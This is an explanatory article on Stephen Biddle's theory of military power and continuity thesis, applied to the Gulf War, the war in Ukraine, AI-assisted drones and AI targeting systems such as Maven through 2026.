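# Stephen Biddle's continuity thesis and the claim that AI will transform warfare

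## Biddle's theory of military power before the debate over AI

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist who has been a professor at Columbia University since 2018, studies why armies win and lose land battles. In his book *Military Power* (2004), he argues that numbers and technology cannot explain those results unless one also knows how each army uses its soldiers and weapons, which he calls force employment. This theory leads to his continuity thesis, which holds that new weapons change the results of land war gradually because armies adapt to them. Biddle developed the argument against a rival view of the 1990s, but it is equally relevant to the later claim that artificial intelligence (AI) will transform warfare.

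The rival view was that a revolution in military affairs had begun, meaning a sudden, discontinuous change in how armies fight that makes existing forces and methods obsolete. The main evidence for it was the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition led by the United States drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996) reports that the coalition sent 795,000 troops and lost 240, which is fewer than one death per 3,000 soldiers and under a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967. Even the best published forecast overestimated casualties by a factor of three, and most were off by more than a factor of ten.

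Before the war, most planners expected future land combat to be an updated version of the tank breakthroughs of the 1940s, with aircraft and missiles in a supporting role. Afterwards, many thought that long-range precision strikes would dominate and that the struggle for information would replace the breakthrough battle. Biddle thought they had misread the war. He argued that the weapons were so effective only because the opposing army had made particular mistakes.

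### The modern system

Industrial artillery and the machine gun made it nearly suicidal for massed troops to cross open ground. Armies spent much of the First World War looking for a solution, and by 1918 they had converged on a set of methods that Biddle calls the modern system. These methods all reduce a force's exposure, meaning how much of it an enemy can see and hit at a given moment.

Cover, which blocks fire, and concealment, which blocks sight, can still defeat very good weapons. In 1991 Iraq's elite Republican Guard heaped loose sand around its tanks instead of digging them in. The heaps were the only features on a flat desert, so they gave away each position from thousands of metres away, and American crews saw their 120 mm rounds pass through the sand, through the vehicle and out the far side. Biddle notes that the same gun cannot shoot through enough solid earth to reach a tank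 dug in below ground level, and that the thermal sights that detected targets in a sandstorm cannot detect a vehicle properly hidden in such a position.

Dispersion reduces the number of people one shell can hit. It also makes cover usable, since a ditch too small to hide a battalion can hide a dozen soldiers. They still have to cross the gaps between pieces of cover, and suppressive fire lets them do so by keeping the defenders' heads down while they move, whether or not it kills anyone. Because ground is irregular, no distant headquarters can plan these movements in detail, so small units under junior leaders choose their own routes and when to move.

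Combined arms means using infantry, armour, artillery and other arms together so that each covers the others' weaknesses. Tank crews see poorly from inside their vehicles and need infantry to deal with hidden soldiers with antitank weapons. In the Sinai in 1973, Israeli tanks sent forward unsupported suffered losses against Egyptian infantry who were only moderately well trained.

Over longer distances, a defender adds depth and reserves. An attacker who breaks through the first position must fight through others behind it, which gives reserves time to reach the threatened sector and counterattack. The attacker knows where the attack will come and can mass troops there while accepting risk elsewhere, but this helps only if those troops survive the approach.

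The method is public knowledge, but many armies cannot carry it out. Scattered units are harder to command than massed ones, and moving from cover to cover is slow. The method requires initiative from junior leaders, which an authoritarian government may have reason to fear, and trust between ranks, which class or ethnic divisions can destroy. Conscripts on short service leave before they have mastered it. Defence in depth means planning to give up territory, which is hard for a small country to accept, and a large force built for counterattack can look to neighbours like preparation for invasion. Governments also tend to put hardware ahead of training in their budgets.

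### What technology changes

Biddle judges an army by three results: the enemy forces it destroys while preserving its own, the ground it takes or holds, and the time it needs. An army can do well on one and poorly on another. For example, an attack that seizes a short stretch of ground and stops to consolidate it limits the risk but gains little. A breakthrough into the enemy's rear, where the supplies and headquarters are, can do well on all three, but breakthroughs are rare.

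His central claim is that technology's effect on these results depends on force employment. If a defender fails to dig in and gets no warning of an attack, the harm depends on the attacker's weapons. Against soldiers on foot, whose light machine guns reach less than 100 metres, the lapse is harmful but not necessarily fatal. Against tanks effective at 500 to 1,000 metres in daylight, it does more damage. The coalition of 1991 had tank guns that could kill with the first shot at 3,000 metres, by day or night, and helicopter missiles with a range of 5,000 metres. Against those weapons, a defender who made the same mistake could lose a large part of its force very quickly.

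A defender who digs in and gets warning suffers much less from the same improvements. Better weapons therefore widen the gap between armies that have mastered the modern system and armies that have not, but they change less when both armies have mastered it. A weapon's proving-ground lethality, meaning what it can do to targets that have not adapted to it, is a poor guide to what it will do to a skilled enemy.

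Technology can still matter a great deal in this theory. Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, denied that a century of weapons development could ever be irrelevant, and wrote that grossly inferior equipment would have been disabling in any era. He also suspected that Iraq, given American equipment and no more skill, would have fared about as badly as it did. Kugler's 2005 review of *Military Power* describes force employment as playing as big a role as numbers and technology, which conveys its importance fairly but makes the three sound like separate contributions to a total. In Biddle's theory, how much a new weapon adds depends on how its targets behave. He therefore advised against modernising faster if that meant having a less skilled army.

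### Two battles chosen to be difficult

For two of his historical tests, Biddle chose battles whose outcomes the explanations he opposed should have predicted well. One was Operation Michael, a German offensive against the British in France that began on 21 March 1918. The Germans had few tanks and only a limited advantage in numbers, and the weapons of the day are supposed to have favoured the defence, so on material grounds the attack should have stalled. Using modern-system tactics, the Germans broke through shallow British defences but failed to turn the breakthrough into a decisive victory. Biddle also considered fog and German mass as alternative explanations.

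Operation Michael also illustrates the role of technology in Biddle's theory. Skill got the Germans through the Allied line, but with the technology of 1918 they could not break through without heavy losses. Their loss rate was at least ten times Israel's in 1967 and at least a hundred times the American rate in 1991.

Operation Goodwood, the British attack in Normandy of 18 to 20 July 1944, reversed the conditions. The attackers had massed armour, heavy air support and superior numbers, which should have brought success if equipment decides battles. They advanced on a narrow front, exposed and with their tanks poorly coordinated with other arms, into a deep, well-camouflaged German defence with large reserves, and they failed. Some historians blame the quality of the German tanks, or doubt that the British commander, Bernard Montgomery, ever meant to break through. Biddle rejects both explanations.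 The two battles are strong evidence against the idea that weapons or numbers suffice by themselves, though two cases cannot establish how often force employment decides the outcome.

### The Gulf War and the battle of 73 Easting

Biddle's opponents relied on the Gulf War, so he began by asking whether their explanations fitted the ground fighting. Bombing had not eliminated the Iraqi army beforehand, since about 2,000 of its tanks survived the air campaign and the Republican Guard fought back. Advanced tanks could not fully explain the coalition's low losses, because US Marines in M60s, a 1960s design, lost fewer tanks than the Army did in modern M1A1s. Iraqi incompetence alone could not explain them either, because earlier armies, such as Israel's in 1967, had lost soldiers at ten or more times the coalition's rate against opponents about as badly outclassed.

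Biddle closely studied the Battle of 73 Easting, named after a map line. On 26 February 1991 the US 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment, advancing through a sandstorm, ran into a Republican Guard brigade near that line. One American troop of 9 tanks and 12 Bradley fighting vehicles hit 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. By the end of the battle the Iraqis had lost 113 armoured vehicles, and Iraqi fire had destroyed one Bradley.

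The Iraqis had piled up sand instead of digging, laid almost no mines and barely coordinated their artillery. Their outposts sent no warning. American air power and this lack of warning each made the other more damaging. After weeks of bombing, Iraqi crews had learned that vehicles drew attacks and that explosions meant aircraft, so many crews were probably away from their tanks when the ground assault began, and some ran for the air raid shelters.

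Biddle used Janus, a computer combat simulation, to test how 73 Easting might have gone under different conditions, including against a better Iraqi army. The simulation used a vehicle-by-vehicle reconstruction of the battle that the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research body where he then worked, had made with the US Army and a Pentagon research agency. He varied two Iraqi errors, the poor positions and the lack of warning, and two American advantages, thermal sights and control of the air.

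When Biddle corrected both Iraqi errors and left American technology unchanged, US losses rose more than twentyfold. Unsigned study notes on *Military Power* give the book's figures as 2 armoured vehicles lost in the base case and 48.3 against the corrected defence, compared with 68 in the real attacking force. Correcting only one error did not save the Iraqis. When Biddle kept the errors and gave the Americans older technology, US losses rose about tenfold.

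Janus simulates troops of American quality unless the experimenter writes in mistakes. The corrected Iraqi defence was therefore almost ideal, combining American skill with Iraqi equipment, and the 48.3 is better read as the extreme of a range than as what a somewhat better Iraqi army would have achieved. The exact figure is less informative than the pattern, which is that removing either the Iraqi errors or the American technology was enough to prevent the one-sided American victory.

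### The statistics and the formal model

The statistical chapter tests whether the argument holds beyond a few battles. It uses three datasets: the Correlates of War data on wars between states, the CDB90 database of individual battles, and MILTECH, which covers military technology. None of them records force employment directly, so Biddle used indirect evidence. For example, he used nationality as a proxy for how an army fights, and he checked whether the spread of outcomes changed over time, as it should if unskilled armies suffer more and more as weapons improve.

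Measures of material superiority, such as population, military spending and troop numbers, predicted victory little better than chance. The data contradicted most of the older theories' testable predictions and fully or largely supported most of Biddle's. However, nationality is a crude stand-in for tactics because it also reflects factors such as wealth, alliances and morale, which the tests cannot fully separate from tactics.

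In an appendix, Biddle turns the theory into equations. The inputs include each side's troop strength and technology, the speed of the assault, the width of the front attacked, the speed of reserves and the fraction of the force exposed to fire. The outputs are casualties, territory gained and duration. Biddle also treats the contest as a game and looks for a saddle point, a pair of choices from which neither side can gain by changing only its own. The model makes trade-offs explicit, such as that a faster assault may reach its objective before the reserves arrive but exposes more of its troops to fire as they cross open ground.

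### Critics and replies

Much of the sharpest criticism came before the book, in a 1997 exchange in *International Security* over the Gulf War article. Daryl Press argued that either the coalition's skill or its technology would have been enough alone to produce the outcome. He pointed out that Marines without the most advanced equipment had beaten an Iraqi counterattack at Burqan, and that Iraqi tanks at Wadi al-Batin had fought at close range and still could not overcome the M1's armour.

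Biddle replied that the Marines at Burqan were mostly defending, which ordinarily brings far fewer losses than the frontal assaults that made up most of the war. At Wadi al-Batin, at least 76 Iraqi tanks had scored between four and eleven hits in total at point-blank range, so the battle was weak evidence of how the M1 would fare against competent gunners. Even these crews had destroyed four M1s by hitting the thinner armour at the side and rear. He added that tanks fight alongside thinly armoured vehicles, whose loss would have raised casualties sharply even if every M1 had survived.

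These are good answers to Biddle's question of why coalition losses were extraordinarily low. Press was asking a less specific question, why the war was one-sided, and his answer to that is harder to dismiss. Someone asking only whether the coalition would have won can accept much of what Press says.

Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts objected that the analysis rested almost entirely on a computer reconstruction of one short battle. They thought superior "situation awareness", knowledge of where friend and enemy are, was a better explanation. Biddle replied that the simulation filled about eight of the article's 40 pages and that the rest drew on histories of the whole war. This answers the charge as they put it, but the claim that a skilled defence would have reduced the effect of American technology still depends on combat simulated without live fire. The simulations took place either in the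 Janus computer model or at the Army's National Training Center in the Mojave Desert, where a practised opposing force with Iraqi-type equipment regularly defeats units in M1A1 tanks.

The *Journal of Strategic Studies* published a roundtable on the book in 2005, with a reply from Biddle. In one of the essays, *Evolution or Revolution?*, Michael Horowitz and Stephen Rosen welcomed the book as "a major contribution to the analysis of military power". Another difficulty is that force employment has causes of its own. Biddle lists the obstacles to the modern system without offering a full theory of which states will overcome them, and a planner has to guess beforehand how well an enemy will fight.

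### Land, sea and air

The theory covers conventional land war for territory and leaves out guerrilla campaigns and war at sea. Biddle expects technology to matter more at sea and in the air because cover is scarce there. Ships on open water and aircraft in the sky also stand out against a nearly empty background, so tactics protect them less than they protect ground troops from better sensors and longer-ranged missiles.

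The Gulf War partly illustrates the contrast. Coalition aircraft quickly crippled Iraq's air defences, then bombed its ground forces almost unopposed for more than a month. Iraq lost an average of about 48 percent of its tanks to the bombing, while the Republican Guard, which was further from the border, lost less than 24 percent.

Land war would come to resemble war at sea if some system could reliably find and destroy any target, regardless of terrain or concealment. Biddle accepted that this would overturn the modern system, but in 2004 he did not think such a development was imminent.

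## What Biddle has said about Ukraine, drones and AI since 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 soon became a hard test of Biddle's thesis. Both armies used drones on a scale no earlier war had seen, along with satellite images and precision weapons. By late summer the front had barely moved for months, and Biddle disagreed with the many commentators who concluded that cheap, accurate weapons had made large attacks impossible. Most of what he has said about AI comes from this dispute, in which he treats it as one of several new technologies and hardly discusses it by itself.

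In November 2022, Biddle made an early version of the argument in *Ukraine and the Future of Offensive Maneuver*, which compares two Ukrainian offensives that began within weeks of each other. Russia had too few troops to be strong everywhere, so it put its better units into deep, prepared positions in Kherson and left Kharkiv to weaker units in thin defences with no support behind them. The Ukrainians broke through at Kharkiv in days, but at Kherson they made little progress for over a month and suffered heavy casualties. Both sides had drones and guided weapons throughout, so the presence of those weapons alone cannot explain the difference. But the defenders in Kharkiv were also less capable soldiers, and Biddle himself gives motivation and supply lines as further causes of Russian defeats that autumn. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that technology was not the deciding factor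 than that defensive depth was the only one.

### The evidence in "Back in the Trenches"

Biddle's fullest statement is "Back in the Trenches", in the September/October 2023 issue of *Foreign Affairs*. Its opening sentence, reprinted in RealClearWorld's *Why New Technology Hasn’t Revolutionized Warfare in Ukraine* (2023), lists AI among the war's advanced technologies, alongside handheld jammers and networked communications. He gave a similar list that October in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Academic Webinar* (2023), when describing the view that new technology has made the battlefield too lethal for attackers to advance. "I don't buy it," he said. He did not analyse AI separately on either occasion, but asked whether the results of the fighting had changed, whatever technologies had produced them.

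Biddle started with tanks, since many people took their heavy losses as proof that they were obsolete. Russia had about 3,400 in active service when it invaded. In the first 350 days it lost at least 1,688, which the open-source group Oryx confirmed from photographs, and perhaps 3,253, as Ukraine's Defence Ministry claimed. That is a loss rate of 50 to 96 percent. Ukraine lost at least 459 of about 900, or 51 percent. Vandenbroeck reproduces most of the article, including the Russian counts, in *The Ukraine Trenches*.

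Biddle's short version of the article for Military Times compares these rates with those of the world wars, when few people thought heavy losses had made the tank obsolete. Germany lost 113 percent of its opening stock of tanks in 1943 and 122 percent in 1944, which was possible only because its factories kept building more. The Soviet Union lost 109 and 80 percent in those years. At Amiens in 1918, Britain lost 98 percent of its tanks in four days.

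The comparison is rough, because a percentage of January's stock ignores the new tanks that went into battle during the year. It also ignores how armies used their tanks. In the October talk Biddle said that Russian pilots avoid Ukrainian air defences by flying low over friendly territory and launching missiles from far away. They lose fewer aircraft that way, but he said the aircraft also "contribute a lot less". An army that held its tanks back for the same reason would also have moderate losses. His figures show that the war was not destroying tanks at an unprecedented rate, but they don't show whether tanks were as useful as before.

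Artillery is Biddle's best evidence for gradual change. He estimates that it caused about 2 casualties per hundred rounds in the First World War, 3 in the Second and 8 in Ukraine, and he describes this as an almost linear rise of 0.05 per year. For Ukraine, he assumes that shells caused 85 percent of the 146,820 Russian casualties that Ukraine's Defence Ministry claimed for the first year of the war, and that Ukraine fired about 1.65 million rounds. This gives 7.6 casualties per hundred rounds, which he rounds up to 8.

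Starting from 2 in 1916, an increase of 0.05 a year gives 3.3 in 1942 and 7.3 in 2022, close to his estimates for both later wars. His estimates actually rise by about 0.04 a year between the world wars and nearly 0.06 a year between World War II and the war in Ukraine.

But three points with an eighty-year gap cannot show when the increase happened. If the rate had stayed near 3 for decades and jumped when drones began finding targets for the guns, the same line would still pass close to all three points. To rule that out, Biddle would need figures from wars in between, such as Korea or the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. The Ukrainian estimate also depends on one side's claims about its enemy's losses. If the true losses were half as high, the rate would be below 4, hardly more than in 1945. The measure also counts only casualties per shell, so it would not reflect a rise in deaths from drones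 that attack soldiers directly.

### Ground gained and lost

Ground has kept changing hands in Ukraine, which is evidence against the claim that new weapons have made attack impossible. Russia's opening invasion was poorly executed but still took more than 42,000 square miles in less than a month. Ukraine recovered over 19,000 square miles around Kyiv in March and early April 2022, 2,300 at Kharkiv in September and almost 470 in the Kherson offensive that began in August. These figures come from the article. The transcript of the talk mentions Kharkiv twice, the second time with "more than 200 square miles". The second mention is presumably a slip for Kherson, for which the figure is too low.

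Other attacks were slow and brought heavy losses. Russia needed almost three months to take Mariupol and ten to take Bakhmut, where it suffered perhaps 60,000 to 100,000 casualties. Biddle finds the same mix of fast and slow attacks in the world wars. In 1914 the German army advanced more than 200 miles in four weeks against machine guns and modern artillery. Its tank-heavy attack at Kursk in 1943 failed to break through, with over 160,000 casualties.

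All the large gains in Ukraine came in 2022, and Ukraine's offensive in summer 2023 went badly. *Seizing the Initiative in Ukraine*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the offensive's main advance at about 90 metres a day, slow even compared with past offensives without surprise or control of the air. Its subtitle refers to a "defense dominant world", the idea Biddle rejects. But the study also reports that Ukraine advanced 590 metres a day in Kherson in 2022, against less organised defences.

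In *How Russia Stopped Ukraine's Momentum*, Biddle blames the failure of Ukraine's 2023 offensive on the deep, prepared defences that Russia had built by late spring. He argues that a breakthrough has long required a defence that is shallow, badly supplied or manned by troops unwilling to fight, and that Russia's no longer was. The failed offensive cannot settle the argument between Biddle and believers in defence dominance, because both expect an attack on deep defences to stall. They disagree about shallow, unsupported defences, which Biddle expects a skilled attacker to break through even when the defender has plenty of drones.

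### How each side reduced the effect of new weapons

Biddle attributes the modest results to counter-adaptation, and his main example is the drone. Early in the war Ukraine relied on the Bayraktar TB2, a large and fairly expensive Turkish drone that was very effective against Russian armoured columns strung out along roads. The columns then became less exposed, and Russian air defences improved and shot down so many Bayraktars that Ukraine stopped flying them. Both armies turned to small drones so cheap that it made no sense to fire a guided missile at one. Defenders countered these with jamming, which breaks the drone's radio link, and with anti-aircraft guns, whose bullets cost less than the drone. Similarly, Russia learned to jam the GPS signals that guide HIMARS, the long-range rockets the United States supplied in June 2022, making the rockets much less accurate.

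He thinks changes in behaviour matter more than these technical countermeasures. According to the article, one volley from an artillery battalion can wipe out 100 soldiers massed in the open on a 200-yard front. If the same soldiers spread out over an area 1,000 yards wide and 200 yards deep, they might lose less than ten percent. If they are also partly hidden and the volley is off centre, they might lose about five percent. Dispersion also makes guided shells less economical, since few two-man foxholes are worth one.

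When asked about Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukrainian units depend on, Biddle said it was very useful but less decisive than it looks, because armies train to fight without communications they might lose.

### Drone videos and the limits of intelligence

Biddle thinks videos from Ukraine are part of the reason many people believe that nothing on the battlefield can hide. Soldiers post film of an FPV drone, a small attack drone steered through its own camera, hitting a tank, but not film of misses or of flights over camouflaged trenches where nothing is visible. Every video therefore shows a visible target, although he said that the "vast majority" of missions find no target. His other evidence that soldiers can hide is the artillery figure, because shells would be killing far more of them if most were visible most of the time.

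This is a good reason to distrust the videos, but a high failure rate does not make drones ineffective, because a cheap weapon that usually fails can still be worth its cost if it sometimes destroys a tank. In a 2023 *Washington Post* column, republished by Almendron, Max Boot cited estimates from the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, that a quadcopter survives only three flights on average and that Ukraine was losing 10,000 drones a month. Boot argued that both sides could afford these losses, since most drones cost thousands or tens of thousands of dollars.

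Biddle came closest to addressing what AI could add in his remarks on intelligence, though he was answering a question about spying and codebreaking. He said that investigators of surprise attacks almost always find that the victim had received warnings. But warnings of attacks that never come are far more common, and a country like Israel cannot call up its reserves for every one. He doubted that better collection would solve this, because people and organisations struggle to pick out the important information, and "human cognitive processes aren't changing radically".

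He then pointed out that in 1944 the Allies could read German communications but still could not break through quickly in Normandy and drive to Berlin, because the German troops were dispersed, concealed and arranged in depth. Codebreaking did much more to help defeat the Japanese navy, because there is little cover at sea.

Biddle did not discuss AI here, and his two arguments apply to it differently. The first depends on people doing the sorting. Software that ranks warnings or targets is meant to take over some of that work, so the slowness of human minds is a weaker objection to it, although commanders still have to decide whether to believe the software. The argument about Normandy is harder to answer, because it implies that even an army with excellent information about its enemy will struggle if the enemy's troops are well protected. However, a drone can give the position of each trench,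 which a decoded message rarely does.

### The danger of innovating too much

Biddle thinks armies should keep adapting. He says that a tank from 1916 would fare badly today, and that loss rates have stayed stable only because both sides keep updating their equipment and tactics. He expects deeper defences, larger reserves and a new type of vehicle in combined-arms forces, which would escort other units and use jammers or guns to protect them from drones. He opposes rebuilding an army on the assumption that everything has changed, for example by scrapping tanks or giving up on large attacks.

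Biddle gives two American examples of too much innovation. In the 1950s the US Air Force designed its aircraft for nuclear war, and they were badly suited to the conventional war it later fought in Vietnam. In 1976 the US Army, impressed by the antitank missiles of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, adopted a doctrine called Active Defense, which relied on mostly static positions with little depth. It later abandoned this for the more traditional AirLand Battle, which it used in Kuwait in 1991. These cases show that a military can innovate too much, but not that this is the more likely mistake, and Biddle acknowledged that many armies have failed by resisting change.

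Although Biddle stresses continuity in warfare, many enthusiasts for cheap drones would agree with his advice on buying weapons. He thinks the United States probably spends too much on very expensive weapons and will need a larger number of weapons. It chooses the expensive ones for their lethality on the proving ground, he argued, and can then afford only a few. He expects each to achieve less than planners hope, because real targets hide and fight back, and he expects losses to be hard to replace.

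### The objection from autonomous drones

Boot answered Biddle by name in his column. He granted that artillery and tanks still mattered but sided with analysts who saw deeper change under way. One was T.X. Hammes of the National Defense University, whom Biddle had quoted in "Back in the Trenches" as a believer in a military revolution. Hammes told Boot that about 90 percent of the weapons in Ukraine were twentieth-century types and that the other 10 percent would transform war. The decisive step, he said, would be AI-enabled drones "hunting autonomously for targets". He asked how anyone could manoeuvre if a defender could put 1,000 of them over a single brigade's front.

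Biddle's October talk contains a partial reply to Boot and Hammes, though he did not mention them. He said that drones had been used heavily since the start of the war and that some offensives had succeeded anyway. He also pointed out that the enemy attacks drones and gives the surviving ones less to find. He would probably say the same about autonomous drones.

That answer is weaker against Hammes's drones than against those of 2023. A drone that finds its own target needs no radio link to a pilot, so it can't be stopped by jamming that link, one of the cheapest countermeasures in Biddle's example. Guns, cover and dispersion remain, but they help a defender who can stay hidden more than an attacker who has to cross open ground. Suppressive fire protects attackers as they cross, but not from a drone already in the air.

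Biddle could fairly conclude from the 2023 evidence that the technologies then in use had not transformed the war in Ukraine. But his figures contain almost no information about what AI would do once armies used it widely. Boot himself wrote that AI had "barely made an impact" in Ukraine, and autonomous hunting drones were only starting to appear.

### Remarks on AI from 2024 to 2026

Biddle seems to have said very little in public about AI or autonomy since 2022. His clearest remark appeared in *War on the Rocks*, a defence website, on 29 April 2026, and his Columbia SIPA faculty page, *Stephen Biddle*, quotes it. The US Navy was preparing to field AI systems that recognise targets and drones that fly autonomously alongside piloted aircraft. Biddle called these technologies untested and drew a comparison with the Battle of Savo Island in August 1942, when a Japanese force surprised Allied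 warships at night and sank four cruisers, although some of the Allied ships had radar. He argued that a navy can have a new system and still not know how to use it well.

In this remark, Biddle applies only half of his theory to AI. He considers whether the navy that owns a new system has the skill to use it, but not how the enemy might adapt. He is also discussing war at sea, where, in his theory, technology has more influence than on land.

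About three years into the war, Biddle also gave an interview for VOA's *NATO armed forces are not ready for a modern drone war*. The written summary includes the title's warning, which came from Ukraine's top drone commander, but none of Biddle's views. His other recent writing is on different subjects, including a March 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article on shipbuilding and production in a long naval war with China, and a March 2026 article there, with Richard Betts, on American strategy in Iran. Nothing in these statements suggests that he has changed his mind about AI, but he has not publicly tested his 2023 argument against the autonomous weapons that came later.

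## AI targeting, sensor fusion and autonomous drones tested against the theory, 2024 to 2026

A few months after "Back in the Trenches", the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reached a similar conclusion about drones. *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024) found that they had transformed the battlefield in Ukraine without causing a revolution in military affairs, partly because each army quickly copied the other's innovations. The drones were also limited because humans still piloted most of them, few belonged to a broad network, and their small size kept their effects local. CNAS added that drones might yet revolutionise war if they became more autonomous and better connected.

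By late 2026 both changes were under way. In mid-2025 the Institute for the Study of War, quoted in Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*, found that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale. In January 2026, Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting, described drones on both sides that sometimes complete the last seconds of an attack on their own. In October 2026, Kakissis (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that AI was making both armies' drones faster and more capable.

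Kasapoğlu finds in *Ukraine’s Drone War*, a mid-2026 study for the Hudson Institute, that a person still flies or supervises most drones while software helps with navigation, recognition or the final approach. One exception is the V2U, a Russian drone that appears to choose targets with an onboard computer.

Networking has changed more. Ukraine's battlefield management system, Delta, now combines live drone video, software that analyses it, secure messaging and a means of telling friend from foe. Delta connects the people who use the drones, but the drones rarely coordinate with one another. Rob Lee, a former US Marine who studies the Russian military and often visits the front, told the podcast ChinaTalk in October 2025 that he had been hearing for two years that swarms would arrive "this year". Shashank Joshi of *The Economist* said on the same podcast that one obstacle is that drones in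 a swarm have to exchange radio signals, which interfere with one another more as the number of drones grows.

### Terminal guidance and the answers to it

With terminal guidance, the pilot of an FPV drone points its camera at a target and presses a button. Software then tracks the target and steers the drone, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Lee would not call this AI, though he noted that some people do.

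*Ukrainian Drones*, an account of the fighting in 2025, describes one such attack on a building that piloted drones had missed. A Bumblebee drone lost contact with its crew as it descended, but kept adjusting its course and exploded against an outside wall. The crew expected the Russians to abandon the position, but could not tell whether the explosion had hurt anyone. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, has published footage of a similar system, the TFL-1, which a company called The Fourth Law makes as an add-on for FPV drones.

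Biddle's framework predicts that troops who can no longer rely on jamming will protect themselves with nets, guns, interceptor drones, decoys and dispersion instead. Russia was using much of this by summer 2025, when Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), described its defences in RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’*. Russian vehicles and positions had netting, bar armour, padding and short-range jammers, and infantry learned to shoot at drones before going to the front. In most cases only a small fraction of Ukraine's drones reached their targets, and fewer still did decisive damage.

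Physical protection can work against a drone whether a person or software is steering it. According to Lee, a Ukrainian brigade needed more than 60 FPV drones in May 2025 to stop two Russian tanks covered by improvised outer shells, and the first tank stopped only because its gearbox exploded.

Russian troops also change the appearance of their vehicles with cages, improvised armour and camouflage. Kasapoğlu reports that this makes recognition software trained on older images less accurate. Ukraine responds by updating the training data with new footage. A similar cycle drove the Bayraktar from the front, but the drone's owner can now retrain software instead of buying a different aircraft.

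Another response is to attack the crews. Bronk reports that casualties among Ukrainian drone operators rose rapidly in the spring and summer of 2025, as Russian forces found their hiding places and hit them with artillery, glide bombs and drones. Terminal guidance does little to protect the crews, because even when the pilot sits far away, someone must launch the drone fairly near the front. An FPV team normally has four members, including one who prepares the explosive.

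Both armies also defeat jamming without AI, by flying drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind them. Jammers have no effect on a signal inside a cable. A rise in successful attacks under heavy jamming would therefore be weak evidence for the value of AI unless the figures separated AI-guided drones from fibre-optic ones.

### The watched zone along the front

A single drone may glimpse a vehicle and then lose it behind trees. Sensor fusion makes the vehicle less likely to escape, because the sighting goes onto a shared map and another drone can continue the search. According to Kasapoğlu, the resulting no-man's-land extends roughly six miles on either side of the front line. Tanks, supply vehicles and even small groups on foot run a severe risk when they move within it.

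The Hedgehog exercise in Estonia in May 2025 gave NATO troops some experience of these conditions. In simulated fighting, a Ukrainian team of about ten used Delta to destroy 17 armoured vehicles and make 30 other strikes in about half a day. The result is alarming for NATO, but it shows proving-ground lethality in Biddle's sense, because the attacking force had not adapted and moved as though the enemy could see only part of the battlefield.

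Armies that have adapted behave as Biddle's theory predicts. Russia sends groups of two to five men to slip between Ukrainian positions, and Lee has often seen only one or two move at a time, some walking ten kilometres past the front line. Ukrainian infantry have orders to let enemy soldiers pass rather than reveal their own positions by shooting. Ground robots carry much of the ammunition, food and water in the most dangerous sectors. Russia also tries armoured attacks in overcast weather, when surveillance drones have trouble flying.

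The Ukrainian front line is extremely thin. Teams of two or three soldiers often hold positions 50 metres apart, which Kasapoğlu converts to 64 to 96 soldiers per mile. He compares this with about 3,500 per mile for Germany on the Western Front in 1915 and 20,000 for Wellington at Waterloo. The long decline fits Biddle's argument for continuity, but the comparison exaggerates the decline because the older figures cover whole divisions or include reserves, while the Ukrainian figure covers only the forward positions. Ukraine is also short of infantry, so its line would be thin even if Russia had fewer drones.

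Surprise remained possible at least until August 2024, when Ukraine broke into Russia's Kursk region. Ukrainian commanders signed non-disclosure agreements, and most soldiers thought they had been moved to the border to defend it. Lee points out that the Russian defenders were poorly trained conscripts with few drones, and that their fortifications, though good, did not form a coherent defensive system. Biddle expects a skilled attacker to break this kind of defence. But because the defenders had few drones, Kursk is not evidence that such an attack would succeed against a weak defence with many drones.

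Lee knew of no comparable breakthrough by either side in the following year. This is harder for Biddle to explain than the change in tactics, because the modern system is supposed to let an army advance under fire as well as survive it. Small groups can cross the watched zone, but the vehicles, reserves and supplies needed to exploit a gap have great difficulty following. Lee thinks an attacker must first suppress or destroy the defender's drone teams, and neither army had managed this on a large scale.

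Some Ukrainian units are trying to advance with few infantry and many drones. Lee counted four drone teams supporting a Ukrainian assault by four to eight soldiers, with two or three drone operators for each infantryman. *Drone Assault and the Future of Maneuver in the Russo-Ukrainian War* (Nastenko and Kofman, 2026) discusses a regiment that Nastenko commands, which also pairs a small infantry force with a much larger drone component. In April 2026 Ukrainian units reportedly captured a Russian position using only aerial drones and ground robots. These small-scale advances fit Biddle's expectation that armies will absorb drones into combined arms, but they have not yet made large breakthroughs possible again.

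### Maven and the air war on Iran

The United States made the largest known use of AI-enabled targeting in its air war on Iran, which lasted from 28 February to 8 April 2026. It used the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the version used by US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024, including satellite images and drone video. Image-recognition models mark possible targets with a box, and people check the labels. The program then ranks the available aircraft and weapons by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike, and the user can order the attack from the same screen. Staff also use a language model, Anthropic's Claude, to ask questions about the data and compare plans.

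CSIS cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets. Al-Monitor (2026), using CSIS figures, reports that the pace later settled at 300 to 500 a day. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* quotes the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, as giving a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days, which averages about 340 a day.

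Faster targeting gives an enemy more reason to hide and disperse, and also to fight in ways that do not depend on the targets being bombed. Iran fought this way. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that Iran had decided from the start to cede the conventional fight, which it knew it would lose. Instead, it attacked the region with over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones, according to *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026). In June its government remained in power and still had tight control of the Strait of Hormuz. An article in Small Wars Journal explains that bombing had so little effect there because ships stay away if the threat is credible, and a credible threat does not require much surviving military strength.

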